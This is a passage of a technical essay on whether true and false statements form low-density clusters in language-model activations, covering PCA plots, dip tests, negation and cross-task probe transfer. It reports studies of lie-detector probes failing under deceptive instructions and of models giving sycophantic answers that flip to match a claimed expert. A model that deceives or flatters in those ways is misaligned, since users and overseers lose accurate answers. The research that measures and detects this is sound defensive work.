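In the example above, excess kurtosis is −1.28 along the truth direction and −1.77 along the topic direction, so a search for the lowest value would also pick the topic direction. Evenly spread points have no dip, yet their excess kurtosis is −1.2, nearly as low as along the truth direction, so a low value isn't enough to show that a dip exists.

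The larger problem appears when there are more dimensions than statements. As with the search for empty hyperplanes, for almost any split of the statements into two halves, there is then a direction along which all the statements in one half share one value and all those in the other half share another. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, proved the corresponding result for kurtosis. With an even number n of points and at least n − 1 dimensions of pure noise, some direction within the noise has an excess kurtosis of exactly −2. In that sample, its kurtosis is lower than that of the truth and topic directions, although it carries no information about truth or topic.

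Such a direction can look convincing. If 1,500 statements each have 5,120 coordinates of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the two spikes are about 3.1 apart. New points from the same noise, projected onto that direction, form a single bell curve centred midway between the spikes, where none of the original points fell.

How much false structure a search over projections can find depends on the ratio of dimensions to points. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied normal data with no structure as both numbers grow. If the ratio grows without limit, then for any distribution, some projection will approximate it. If the ratio settles at a constant, some shapes become impossible, but various non-normal ones remain. All projections look normal only if the ratio falls to zero. The 1,500 conjunctions have 3.4 dimensions per statement, which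 is far from zero.

The first of these results guarantees that projection pursuit can produce a picture of separate clusters even from data without clusters, so such a picture isn't evidence that the clusters exist. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) instead presents the result as a reason to expect that projection pursuit can display clusters of different cell types.

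A projection with a given shape might exist in the data and still be too hard for an algorithm to find. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) worked out exactly which shapes a broad class of efficient algorithms, including many gradient-based ones, can extract from pure noise when the numbers of points and dimensions are comparable. They suggest that a projection whose shape falls outside that set is evidence of real structure. The result assumes independent normal noise, so a researcher would have to account for the correlations between the coordinates of real activations before using it.

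Searching fewer dimensions reduces the risk. Keeping the first 20 principal components of 1,500 activations leaves 75 statements per dimension. This helps only if truth accounts for enough of the variance to appear in those components, which it may not in a dataset with many topics. Grozavescu and Girolami's bounds suggest that halving the strength of the separation's signal in the data multiplies the number of points needed by 16 for PCA to detect the direction, and by 256 for a kurtosis search to find it, even if the search is confined to the right subspace. In their simulations, the difference between the two methods roughly matched the prediction when the dimension of the search was held fixed.

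### What would count as evidence of a valley

The main safeguard is to choose the direction on one set of statements and draw the histogram with another. This matters for probes as well as for unsupervised searches. The simplest probe direction, which Marks and Tegmark recommend, runs from the average false activation to the average true one. In pure noise with coin-toss labels, the two averages still differ a little by chance in each coordinate. Over 5,120 coordinates and 1,500 points, those differences add up to

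√(4 × 5,120 / 1,500) ≈ 3.7 standard deviations.

The training points would then show two humps, with the density between them falling to 36 per cent of the peak, while new points would show one hump. The effect is smaller in real activations, where a few directions account for much of the variance, but a plot of the training statements cannot rule it out.

The held-out set also has to be large enough for a dip to show. Poulis and colleagues held back 478 city statements. Suppose those follow two normal curves that a probe can separate with 90 per cent accuracy. A histogram bar half a standard deviation wide would contain about 42 statements at the boundary and 49 at each peak. Counts of this size vary by about 7 by chance, so the dip would be indistinguishable from random variation. At 95 per cent accuracy, the counts would be about 25 and 47, and the dip would be visible. Chance can also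 create dips. Schilling and colleagues cite an experiment by Murphy, who drew 12 histograms of 50 random values from a single normal distribution; about eight of them could reasonably pass for two-peaked.

A formal test avoids judging humps by eye. The dip test, which J. A. Hartigan and P. M. Hartigan published in 1985, measures how far the sample is from the nearest distribution with one peak:

D = min over single-peaked F of max over x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)|,

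where Fₙ(x) is the share of sample points at or below x and F(x) is the corresponding share for the single-peaked distribution. One then compares D with the values that arise in samples of the same size from an even spread, which is about the hardest single-peaked case to tell from two peaks. The test doesn't assume that the groups are normal. But its usual p-value is valid only for a direction chosen without looking at the points being tested. Someone who tries every layer and reports the deepest dip has searched again.

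A null comparison that repeats the whole procedure can correct for that. For a labelled direction, researchers can shuffle the labels, retrain the probe, choose the layer in the same way, and measure the dip in held-out statements each time. For an unsupervised search, they can generate normal data with the same covariance matrix as the activations and run the search on them. If 999 such runs all produce a shallower dip than the real data, the chance of getting a dip that deep without a real valley is about one in a thousand.

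A real dip in the histogram may reflect a difference other than truth. If the probe's direction partly tracks topic, the two humps can be statements about cities and statements about Spanish words. The labels should therefore show that most statements in one hump are true and most in the other are false, and the dip should persist within each topic. Overall cluster-quality scores, which compare distances within and between groups, can't replace this check, because noise in thousands of other directions can hide a dip along the probe's direction.

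A valley in the histogram that passes these checks is strong evidence of low-density separation. Pavlidis and colleagues note that projection can't move points farther apart, so if few points land at the boundary, the whole hyperplane must run through a sparse region. A histogram without a valley is weaker evidence that there is no gap, because the gap may be curved, as it is between two concentric spheres, and no flat boundary would show it.

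The search may also have missed the right direction. When Grozavescu and Girolami added irrelevant coordinates to their simulated data, the directions found by an unrestricted search showed almost no structure in held-out points. With 800 validation points, noise could make a wrong direction score better than the right one. With 12,800, the right direction scored higher, but it was not among the candidates the search had produced.

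## Do true and false statements separate in principal-component plots?

The best-known scatter plots showing true and false statements as two clusters were made by Marks and Tegmark with LLaMA-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. Each dot is the activation for one statement, coloured by whether the statement is true, and the axes are the first two principal components. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the dots for simple true statements lie on one side and those for simple false statements on the other.

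PCA doesn't use labels, so a split between true and false statements in a PCA plot can't come from fitting a direction to the labels, as it can with a probe. But PCA shows the directions along which activations vary most, and Marks and Tegmark wrote their statements so that little other than truth would vary.

### The statements and the plots

Each of Marks and Tegmark's "curated" datasets has one topic and one sentence pattern. For the city statements, they took cities with more than 500,000 people, left out city-states and cities that share a name, and wrote one true and one false statement about each. Another dataset has 354 statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed ambiguous words by hand. Two more datasets each contain 1,980 number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The rest negate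 these statements or join two city statements with "and" or "or".

Three "uncurated" datasets come from other researchers. The first contains 1,200 claims about companies. The second contains 4,450 statements from CommonClaim, which were generated by GPT-3 and labelled by people. The third contains 31,960 factual claims from CounterFact, such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish". These statements vary much more in topic and wording, and Marks and Tegmark note that some are ambiguous or malformed.

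The patching experiment that led them to use the end of the statement had a prompt with examples marked TRUE or FALSE. For the plots, they removed the examples and gave the model only the statement, so that nothing prompted it to consider whether the statement was true. They then took the activation at the full stop, from the last layer where patching that position had an effect, and subtracted the dataset's average activation. Any layer from early-middle to late-middle gave similar plots. The evidence for using the full stop is weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, where patching it had an effect for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

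In the two larger models, true and false statements in every curated dataset separate along the top two principal components. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's perfect score on its own training data. By Cover's formula, a straight line across a plane can produce only about 2.2 million of the 2^1500 possible labellings of 1,500 points. Because the components are computed without the labels, a clear split is practically impossible by chance, even with some points on the wrong side.

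### How the design made truth prominent

Truth appears in the top two components only if it accounts for more variance than nearly everything else in the data. If a share p of the statements is true and the average true and false activations are a distance Δ apart, truth contributes

p(1 − p)Δ²

to the variance along the line between the averages. Marks and Tegmark's design keeps this term large and the competing sources of variance small.

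Truth contributes the most variance when half the statements are true, as in their datasets. For the conjunctions, they made each part true with probability 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, so that the whole conjunction is true half the time. If only a tenth of the statements were true, truth would contribute about a third as much. Someone with unlabelled statements can't arrange an even split.

The sentence pattern has the largest effect on how much other variance competes with the difference between true and false statements. When every sentence reads "The city of X is in Y", the activations can't vary with grammar, length or subject matter.

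Even a fixed pattern was not enough for the number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers, and that it places one and ten considerably farther apart than fifty and sixty. When they included numbers down to one, size dominated the top components, so they used only the numbers from 51 to 99, without the multiples of ten. Narrowing the range from 1–99 to 51–99 would cut the variance due to size to about a quarter if the model spaced numbers evenly, or to about a twenty-third if it spaced them logarithmically, which fits their description better.

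Reading the activation at the full stop reduces the variance due to the last word, which could otherwise make the statements group by country. The full stop is the same token in every statement, so any difference between the activations there must come from what the model computed about the earlier words.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared readings at the full stop and the last word for pairs of CounterFact statements in small models. Before the first layer, the AUROC was 0.5 at the full stop, as expected when the model hasn't computed anything yet. At the last word it averaged 0.534 over six models, so the words alone carried a slight signal. Reading at the last word also made truth look simpler than it is, because the advantage of a full linear probe over a single direction fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini attributes this drop to the identity of the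 final word.

Subtracting the average doesn't change a plot of one dataset, because PCA already does that, but subtracting each dataset's own average can change a plot that combines several. In the earlier example of cities and Spanish words, the variance was 17 along the topic direction and 5 along the truth direction. Centring each topic separately removes the distance between the topics, so the topic variance drops to 1 and the truth direction becomes the first component. This requires knowing each statement's topic but not whether it is true.

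Poulis and colleagues measured how much prominence depends on the statements. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they calculated the share of variance along a trained probe's direction and along the most variable direction perpendicular to it.

| Statements | Variance along truth direction | Variance along largest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| One city and its country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
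| The same, negated | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| How many of two cities are in a country | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Arithmetic with one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic with three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

If variance were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, each direction would account for 0.024 per cent of it. The truth direction for city statements has about 700 times that share, though another direction has more. These shares include variation among the true statements and among the false ones, so the difference between true and false statements explains only part of the truth direction's share.

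Correct and incorrect sums with one operation show that a feature can be separable without being prominent. They separate along the probe's direction at this layer, but another direction has 32 times as much variance, so a plot of the top two components could easily miss the split. Poulis and colleagues' published projections show the split because the researchers used the labels to choose the horizontal axis.

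### Truth, likelihood and compliance

True sentences also tend to be more probable than false ones, so the plots might separate likely from unlikely text instead of true from false statements. A plot of the city statements can't rule this out, because truth and LLaMA-2-70B's log probability are strongly correlated there. The correlation is even higher for the Spanish words, at 0.95, and negating the statements reverses it to −0.89. The correlation also reverses for cities, because the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A plot of the negated statements alone can't rule out this explanation either, because a split by likelihood would still separate true statements from false ones, with the two groups in swapped positions.

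To distinguish truth from likelihood, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset with no factual claims. They used LLaMA-13B to generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on the Spanish words but worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood are opposed. Probes trained on cities and negated cities together got better at classifying negated Spanish statements. The activations therefore carry information about truth that isn't just likelihood.

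One result doesn't fit this neatly. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of LLaMA-2-13B along various directions and measured how far the model's true-or-false output for false statements about Spanish words moved towards its output for true ones. Shifting by the difference between the average activations for true and false statements about cities moved it 77 per cent of the way, and shifting by the difference between likely and unlikely text moved it 70 per cent. This may be because truth and probability are highly correlated for the statements about Spanish words, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among their open questions.

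A test on a newer model supports the distinction between truth and likelihood but raises another problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B with Marks and Tegmark's city and Spanish statements, including the negated ones. They then gave the model a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made the next wrong answer more likely than the right one. The probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.98.

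In another test, the right answer broke a formatting instruction that the wrong answer followed. For a request to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's answer was either "(13)" or "[11]". The AUROC was 0.07, so the probe nearly always scored the wrong answer higher. The probe was trained only on bare statements, which could be part of the reason, but a version trained in conversation format still scored only 0.11.

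Obedience isn't an issue in the original plots, because a statement about Paris doesn't come with instructions. But the result affects what we can call the direction that separates the statements. When von Klinski and colleagues added a third topic and training examples in which the system prompt required a false answer, their new probe scored 1.00 on both tests. It seems that Llama 3.3 70B has a direction that tracks truth when truth and obedience conflict, but simple true and false statements aren't enough to identify it.

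Marks and Tegmark report narrower limits. They couldn't distinguish truth from common belief, and they studied only LLaMA-2 models, so they couldn't say whether other model families would give the same plots.

### Newer models and less uniform statements

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes similar plots for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. In the Llama model, true and false statements about cities began to separate at layer 8 and stayed apart up to the last layer. True and false statements in the CommonClaim and CounterFact datasets didn't separate.

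Unlike in the original measurement, Long and colleagues told the model to judge each statement as "True" or "False" and read the activation just before it answered. The clusters could reflect the answer that the model was about to give. In one condition, they told the model to answer deceptively, and it judged only about 10 per cent of the affirmative templated statements correctly. The city statements still formed two groups. But when nearly all the answers are wrong, sorting statements by truth gives nearly the same two groups as sorting them by the model's answer, so the plot doesn't show whether the clusters reflect truth or the answer.

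The overlap on open-domain claims could have two causes. Long and colleagues think that vocabulary and grammar dominate the top components when sentences vary more. The model was also less accurate on these claims. Under the neutral instruction, it classified 75 per cent of CounterFact statements and 76 per cent of CommonClaim statements correctly, compared with 97 per cent of the affirmative templated statements. These errors may contribute to the overlap, but they don't explain the single cloud on their own. If the statements clustered by the model's answer, errors would put dots of the wrong colour into each cluster, but both clusters would still be visible.

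Two other findings suggest that truth is present in such data but not prominent. Ravfogel and colleagues used only the CounterFact statements about which language a person speaks, and a linear classifier separated true from false with more than 95 per cent accuracy at every middle and late layer of Llama-3-8B. Restricting the data to one relation has much the same effect as using a template. Marks and Tegmark projected uncurated statements onto the first principal component of the city statements in LLaMA-2-13B, and true and false statements separated. Because the direction came from the city statements, this separation didn't require truth to be among the largest sources of variance in the uncurated data.

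The corresponding plots for Gemma are weaker evidence because they show layer 16, where Long and colleagues' linear probes were only 56 to 62 per cent accurate. At layer 21, the better type of probe reached at least 82 per cent under all three instructions. The true and false claims may overlap at layer 16 because the model has not yet computed which are true.

A clear split on varied statements can also be misleading. *HD-NDEs* (2025), which introduces a method for detecting false output, plots assorted factual statements and finds heavy overlap between the true and false ones. Its plot of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, shows a much clearer split. The paper attributes this to the TruthfulQA answers having been selected to differ substantially in wording, which would make them easier to tell apart whether or not the model represents their truth.

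The choice of layer can introduce a similar error. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) plots three models at the layer with the highest ratio of the distance between the average true and false activations to the spread within each group. On synthetic data, this rule selected layers 12, 14 and 18. On FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, it selected layer 0 in all three models. The true and false activations overlap heavily at that layer, and the paper attributes the high ratio to differences in the words themselves.

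### Whether the plots show a gap

For simple templated statements, the plots are good evidence that a flat boundary separates true from false, because a line that divides the dots in the plot corresponds to a hyperplane in the full activation space. They also suggest strongly that truth accounts for much of the variation in activations on those datasets. How much it accounts for depends on both the model and the dataset, and the effect largely disappears when the same model processes sums or lists of cities.

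Evidence for a density valley is harder to get from these plots, partly because a cloud that is blue on the left and red on the right looks like two groups even if the dots are densest where the colours meet. For example, suppose a model represented number comparisons only by the first number minus the second. All true "larger than" statements would lie on one side of zero and all false ones on the other. But 40 pairs of numbers in the dataset differ by one, and only one pair, 51 and 99, differs by 48, so the statements would be densest near the boundary and sparser away from it. LLaMA-2-13B may do something like this, since the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements is opposite to that for "smaller than" statements.

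An empty band that remained visible without the colours would be much better evidence. PCA is less likely to produce such a band by accident than a search for two-peaked projections, because it picks directions by their variance, not by the shape of the distribution. In pure normal noise, the points along the first component still form a single bell curve, however many dimensions there are. A histogram along the first component, with a dip test, would therefore be informative and easy to make from the activations behind the plots, but neither Marks and Tegmark nor Long and colleagues report one. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026), which applies PCA to Gemma 3 4B, states that it uses the first two components only for visualisation and derives no clustering statistic from them. It also checks whether the first component merely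 tracks the length of the activation vectors, since such a component could be prominent but have little to do with meaning.

Vicidomini measured separation on 250 pairs of CounterFact statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found no distinct clusters. His axes were the main directions of the differences between paired true and false statements, which should separate true from false statements better than ordinary principal components do. The distance between the average true and false activations was only 0.55 times the spread of the activations, and the plot showed a gradual change from false to true. The best single direction gave an AUROC of 0.79. If the true and false activations were normally distributed along it, their means would be 1.15 standard deviations apart, well short of the two needed for a dip between them. But the model is small and completed only 32 per cent of a sample of CounterFact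 prompts correctly, so this is a hard case for finding clusters.

A clustering algorithm might well separate true from false city statements without labels, because truth is prominent in a large model's activations for these statements. The plots of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give little reason to expect the same for a mixed collection of claims, because the directions with the most variance in those activations mainly reflect how the sentences are written.

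## Does one boundary serve different kinds of statement?

True and false statements separate most clearly in plots of datasets with a single topic and sentence pattern. Collections that someone would want to sort without labels are usually more mixed. If truth formed one cluster in such a collection, the true statements about cities, the true negations and the true sums would all lie in one dense region, and the false ones in another. Each kind of statement could instead form its own two groups, one true and one false. A single hyperplane might still separate the true group from the false group for every kind, or each kind might need a different hyperplane.

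### Probes that fail on "not"

Inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth and changes little else, so it is a simple way to test whether a boundary works for different kinds of statement. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) trained probes on affirmative statements about subjects such as animals, elements and inventions, using a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The probes were small neural networks, so they could learn curved boundaries as well as flat ones. On scientific facts, which were not in the training data, the probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of affirmative statements correctly, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. For companies, it fell from 72–77 per cent to 43–56 per cent.

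A probe whose output was unrelated to truth would score about 50 per cent. The lower score of 37 per cent means that the probe still responds to something related to truth, but that "not" reverses the relation.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative versions of the test statements to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60 per cent. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not more widely. The retrained probes may have failed for a simpler reason. The 550 negations made up only about 3 per cent of the training data, so a probe could misclassify them and still fit the training data well.

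Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a feature might be how closely the things named in a statement are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated, even in the false statement "The city of Beijing is not in China". Association therefore correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. If a model's activations carry both features, the line from false to true should point towards "true and associated" for affirmative statements and towards "true and not associated" for negated ones. In LLaMA-2-13B at layer 12, the two lines were roughly at right angles, as one would expect if the features were about equally strong.

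### A general direction and one that depends on polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe this pattern with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving aside differences in topic and wording, the activation is roughly

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation, t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction whose sign depends on polarity. The difference between true and false is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. *Truth is Universal* reports this two-dimensional structure in models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 families.

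Despite its name, t_P separates statements by the product τp, not by whether they are affirmative or negated. This product is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". For these sentences, t_P is the direction of Marks and Tegmark's association feature.

To estimate the directions, Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms and averaged the activations for each form:

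t_A = mean(affirmative true) − mean(affirmative false)
t_N = mean(negated true) − mean(negated false)
t_G ∝ t_A + t_N and t_P ∝ t_A − t_N.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the affirmative direction t_A gave an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones, so it nearly always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction t_G gave 0.95 on the negated statements, which shows that the activations contained usable information about their truth and that t_A was the wrong direction for reading it.

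The angle between t_A and t_N shows which component is larger. If the two vectors are equally long, t_G and t_P are perpendicular. With g and q as the lengths of t_G and t_P in the formula for h,

cos(t_A, t_N) = (g² − q²) / (g² + q²).

The cosine is 0 when g and q are equal, which fits the right angle in LLaMA-2-13B. It approaches −1 when the polarity-dependent part dominates. This may be the case for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in the same model, whose two lines point in opposite directions. Vicidomini measured −0.415, which would make q about 1.6 times g. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that the balance also changes with depth, with t_P dominating in early layers and t_G in later ones.

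### Four groups instead of two

On this account, affirmative and negated statements together form four groups at the corners of a rectangle:

| Statement | Truth | Position along t_G | Position along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | +g | +q |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | +g | −q |
| Paris is in Japan | false | −g | −q |
| Paris is not in France | false | −g | +q |

Suppose g is 2 and q is 3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. True and false statements are then 4 apart along t_G, and a boundary halfway between them runs through a density valley and classifies 98 per cent of the statements in all four groups correctly. But the two groups of true statements are 6 apart, so each is closer to a group of false statements than to the other true group.

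K-means with two clusters would therefore put "Paris is in France" in the same cluster as "Paris is not in France", and each cluster would be half true and half false. A probe trained only on the affirmative statements would classify nearly all of them correctly but get 92 per cent of the negated ones wrong.

The word "not" may also shift all negated statements in some third direction. The four groups can then pair up by truth, by polarity or by association. If they are compact and equal in size, k-means returns whichever pairing has the widest gap. A researcher can remove the polarity shift by centring affirmative and negated statements separately. This leaves the association feature unchanged, because each average lies midway between the true and false groups of that polarity. Vicidomini also found that t_P was the dominant direction in the differences between paired true and false statements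 when the pairs included both polarities.

The cluster assumption can still hold in this arrangement, since each of the four groups has a single label. But if only the affirmative statements were labeled, spreading those labels to the nearest group would give the negated statements the wrong labels.

Training on both affirmative and negated statements largely solves the problem for simple statements. The classifier in *Truth is Universal*, which estimates t_G and the polarity of each statement, was 94 per cent accurate on simple true and false statements. It also detected lies in 52 scenarios that were more realistic, with 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary logistic regression. In a discussion of the work, Bürger acknowledged that t_G might be a combination of several features, which could stop varying together on other kinds of text.

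Other logical changes to a statement seem to hurt probe performance less than changes in the work needed to check it. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on simple statements transfer well to logical transformations of them, although not every model has a consistent truth direction. Poulis and colleagues also found good transfer to negations and conjunctions at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but a probe trained on city statements did much worse on statements about how many of five cities are in a country. Training on counts of two cities didn't help. The resulting probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counts of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on counts of five.

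Both counting tasks are about cities, so subject matter wasn't the obstacle. A probe trained on one-operation sums reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on city facts, their negations and their conjunctions, but did badly on sums with two or three operations. The longer sums may need a different direction, or the model may not have computed the answer by the full stop.

### Answers that cluster by task

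*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of material, using models' own answers rather than statements the models read. The seven datasets cover general knowledge (Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). The study used three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. The main results come from the last layer of the Qwen model, at the token that ends the answer, and the results for the other models were similar.

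Probes trained on the three general-knowledge datasets worked fairly well on one another's answers. Probes trained on biology or mathematics mostly failed on other datasets, and other probes failed on those two subjects. The cosine similarity between probe directions was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 between TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Probes tended to transfer better between tasks whose directions had higher cosine similarity, with a correlation of 0.59.

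"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these cosines. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the Qwen model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02. Two tasks with a cosine of 0.3 could therefore have a good deal in common.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These were as accurate as the ordinary probes, but for most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15 per cent of the coordinates they used. This low overlap does not necessarily mean that the probes read different features. When several coordinates carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps.

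Their tests of mixed training don't depend on comparing weights. Probes trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. A weighted combination of the other six probes' directions also did worse, even when the researchers fitted the combination to the seventh task's labels. A more flexible classifier, which routed each answer to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

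However, a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as seven separate probes. Adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well, which Azizian and colleagues take as evidence that the probes' directions are nearly orthogonal. One direction can therefore rank right answers above wrong ones on seven quite different tasks, provided that each task contributed to it.

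Even if a probe ranks answers well within every task, one boundary may not serve them all, because the best cut-off may differ between subjects such as biology and mathematics. When Azizian and colleagues tested probes at their default threshold on a task missing from the training data, the probes classified 34 per cent of wrong answers as correct on average, and at least 69 per cent in the worst fifth of cases. A poor direction or a misplaced threshold could cause such errors.

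### What the t-SNE plots can show

Azizian and colleagues also plotted the activations with t-SNE (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008). Most tasks formed separate clusters, with some mixing among the three general-knowledge datasets. The distinction between right and wrong answers was secondary and appeared within the clusters.

Unlike PCA, t-SNE doesn't project the points onto a plane. It gives each pair of points a weight that depends on their distance,

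exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

and adjusts σᵢ until every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on a page so that close neighbours in the data are, as far as possible, close neighbours in the plot. Because σᵢ is larger where points are sparse, the plot evens out differences in density. The size of an island and the width of the gap around it therefore say little about the original space. With a small neighbourhood setting, t-SNE can even break up structureless noise into clumps.

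Accidental clumps wouldn't match the seven tasks, though, since the algorithm doesn't receive the task labels. The plots are good evidence that a biology answer's near neighbours are mostly other biology answers. Texts that differ in subject and format would probably group this way whether or not the model represented correctness.

The plots are much weaker evidence that correctness has no common direction. Suppose activations vary equally in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and right and wrong answers differ by 1.2 along one of them. A probe along that direction would have an AUROC of 0.80. Yet the average squared distance between two answers is 200 if both are right and 201.4 if one is right and the other wrong. This small difference hardly affects which points are neighbours, so t-SNE would mix right and wrong answers together.

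Because the answers are generated, difficulty may also explain part of the failure to transfer. A probe might predict arithmetic errors from the number of steps and general knowledge errors from how obscure a name is. Those cues would need different directions even if the model represented truth the same way in both subjects.

### Evidence for a shared direction

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, also studied the correctness of models' outputs, but they trained on more than 40 datasets. Adding different datasets significantly improved performance on unfamiliar tasks and subjects, and it mattered more than adding examples. They conclude that a universal hyperplane may exist. Azizian and colleagues had only six tasks to train probes on, three of them similar, so the two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

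In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have some truth directions that are shared across kinds of statement and others that are specific to certain kinds. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and wrote or adapted statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others, but mostly failed on sycophantic answers (AUROCs around 0.55), in which the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Failure to transfer between two datasets therefore does not prove that they lack a common direction.

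In one of those datasets, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person, and true statements are labeled as lies because they go against what the user expects. A probe trained on this dataset scored only 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. A direction that works on every dataset must therefore rank true statements above false ones in most contexts and below them in this one, so it can't depend on factual truth alone.

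Ying and colleagues also found a better way than the ordinary cosine to compare probes. For probe directions w_A and w_B, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, they compute

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B).

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test examples explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

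Two probes can have perpendicular directions and still produce highly correlated scores. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.98. Real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others. Ying and colleagues put the effective dimension of their data below 100 in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Low cosines like those that Azizian and colleagues report may therefore exaggerate how much the probes differ, although this doesn't explain the failures to transfer.

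To show that more and less general directions coexist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. They found five perpendicular directions that separated true from false statements across datasets. After removing these and some directions that only a few datasets shared, they still found directions that classified one kind of statement accurately but performed close to chance on the others.

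### A shared direction with local clusters

A simple model shows how these findings fit together. Suppose true and false examples are 4 standard deviations apart in every task, but the direction from false to true varies by task. Each task's separation is the sum of a component of length 2 that all tasks share and a component of length √12 ≈ 3.5 that is specific to the task. The specific components are perpendicular to the shared one and to each other. The cosine between any two tasks' truth directions is then 4/16 = 0.25.

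A probe trained on K tasks adds up their directions. The shared components reinforce one another, while the specific ones partly average out. On a new task, the distance between true and false along the probe's direction is

4 / √(4 + 12/K)

standard deviations, which rises towards 2 as K increases. If the groups are normally distributed, the AUROCs are as follows.

| Tasks in training | AUROC on those tasks | AUROC on a new task |
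|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

A probe trained on one task transfers poorly. A probe trained on six tasks still does clearly worse on a new task than a probe trained on that task, which is what Azizian and colleagues found. A probe trained on 40 tasks does nearly as well on new tasks as on its training tasks, much as Liu and colleagues found when they trained on more varied data. The same underlying geometry could therefore produce either group's result.

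Even so, the shared direction is of little use for low-density separation. With 40 tasks, true and false examples are only about 2 standard deviations apart along it, so the histogram has almost no dip. Each task has a clear low-density gap between its true and false examples, but the gaps run in different directions, and the shared boundary cuts across them through dense regions. Differences in the tasks' positions along the shared direction would blur the histogram further, unless the researcher centred each task separately.

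An algorithm may also group statements by task before it separates true from false, as in the example of cities and Spanish words. This fits the islands in the t-SNE plots. A method would then have to divide each island again, and the largest difference within an island might be association, difficulty or wording rather than truth.

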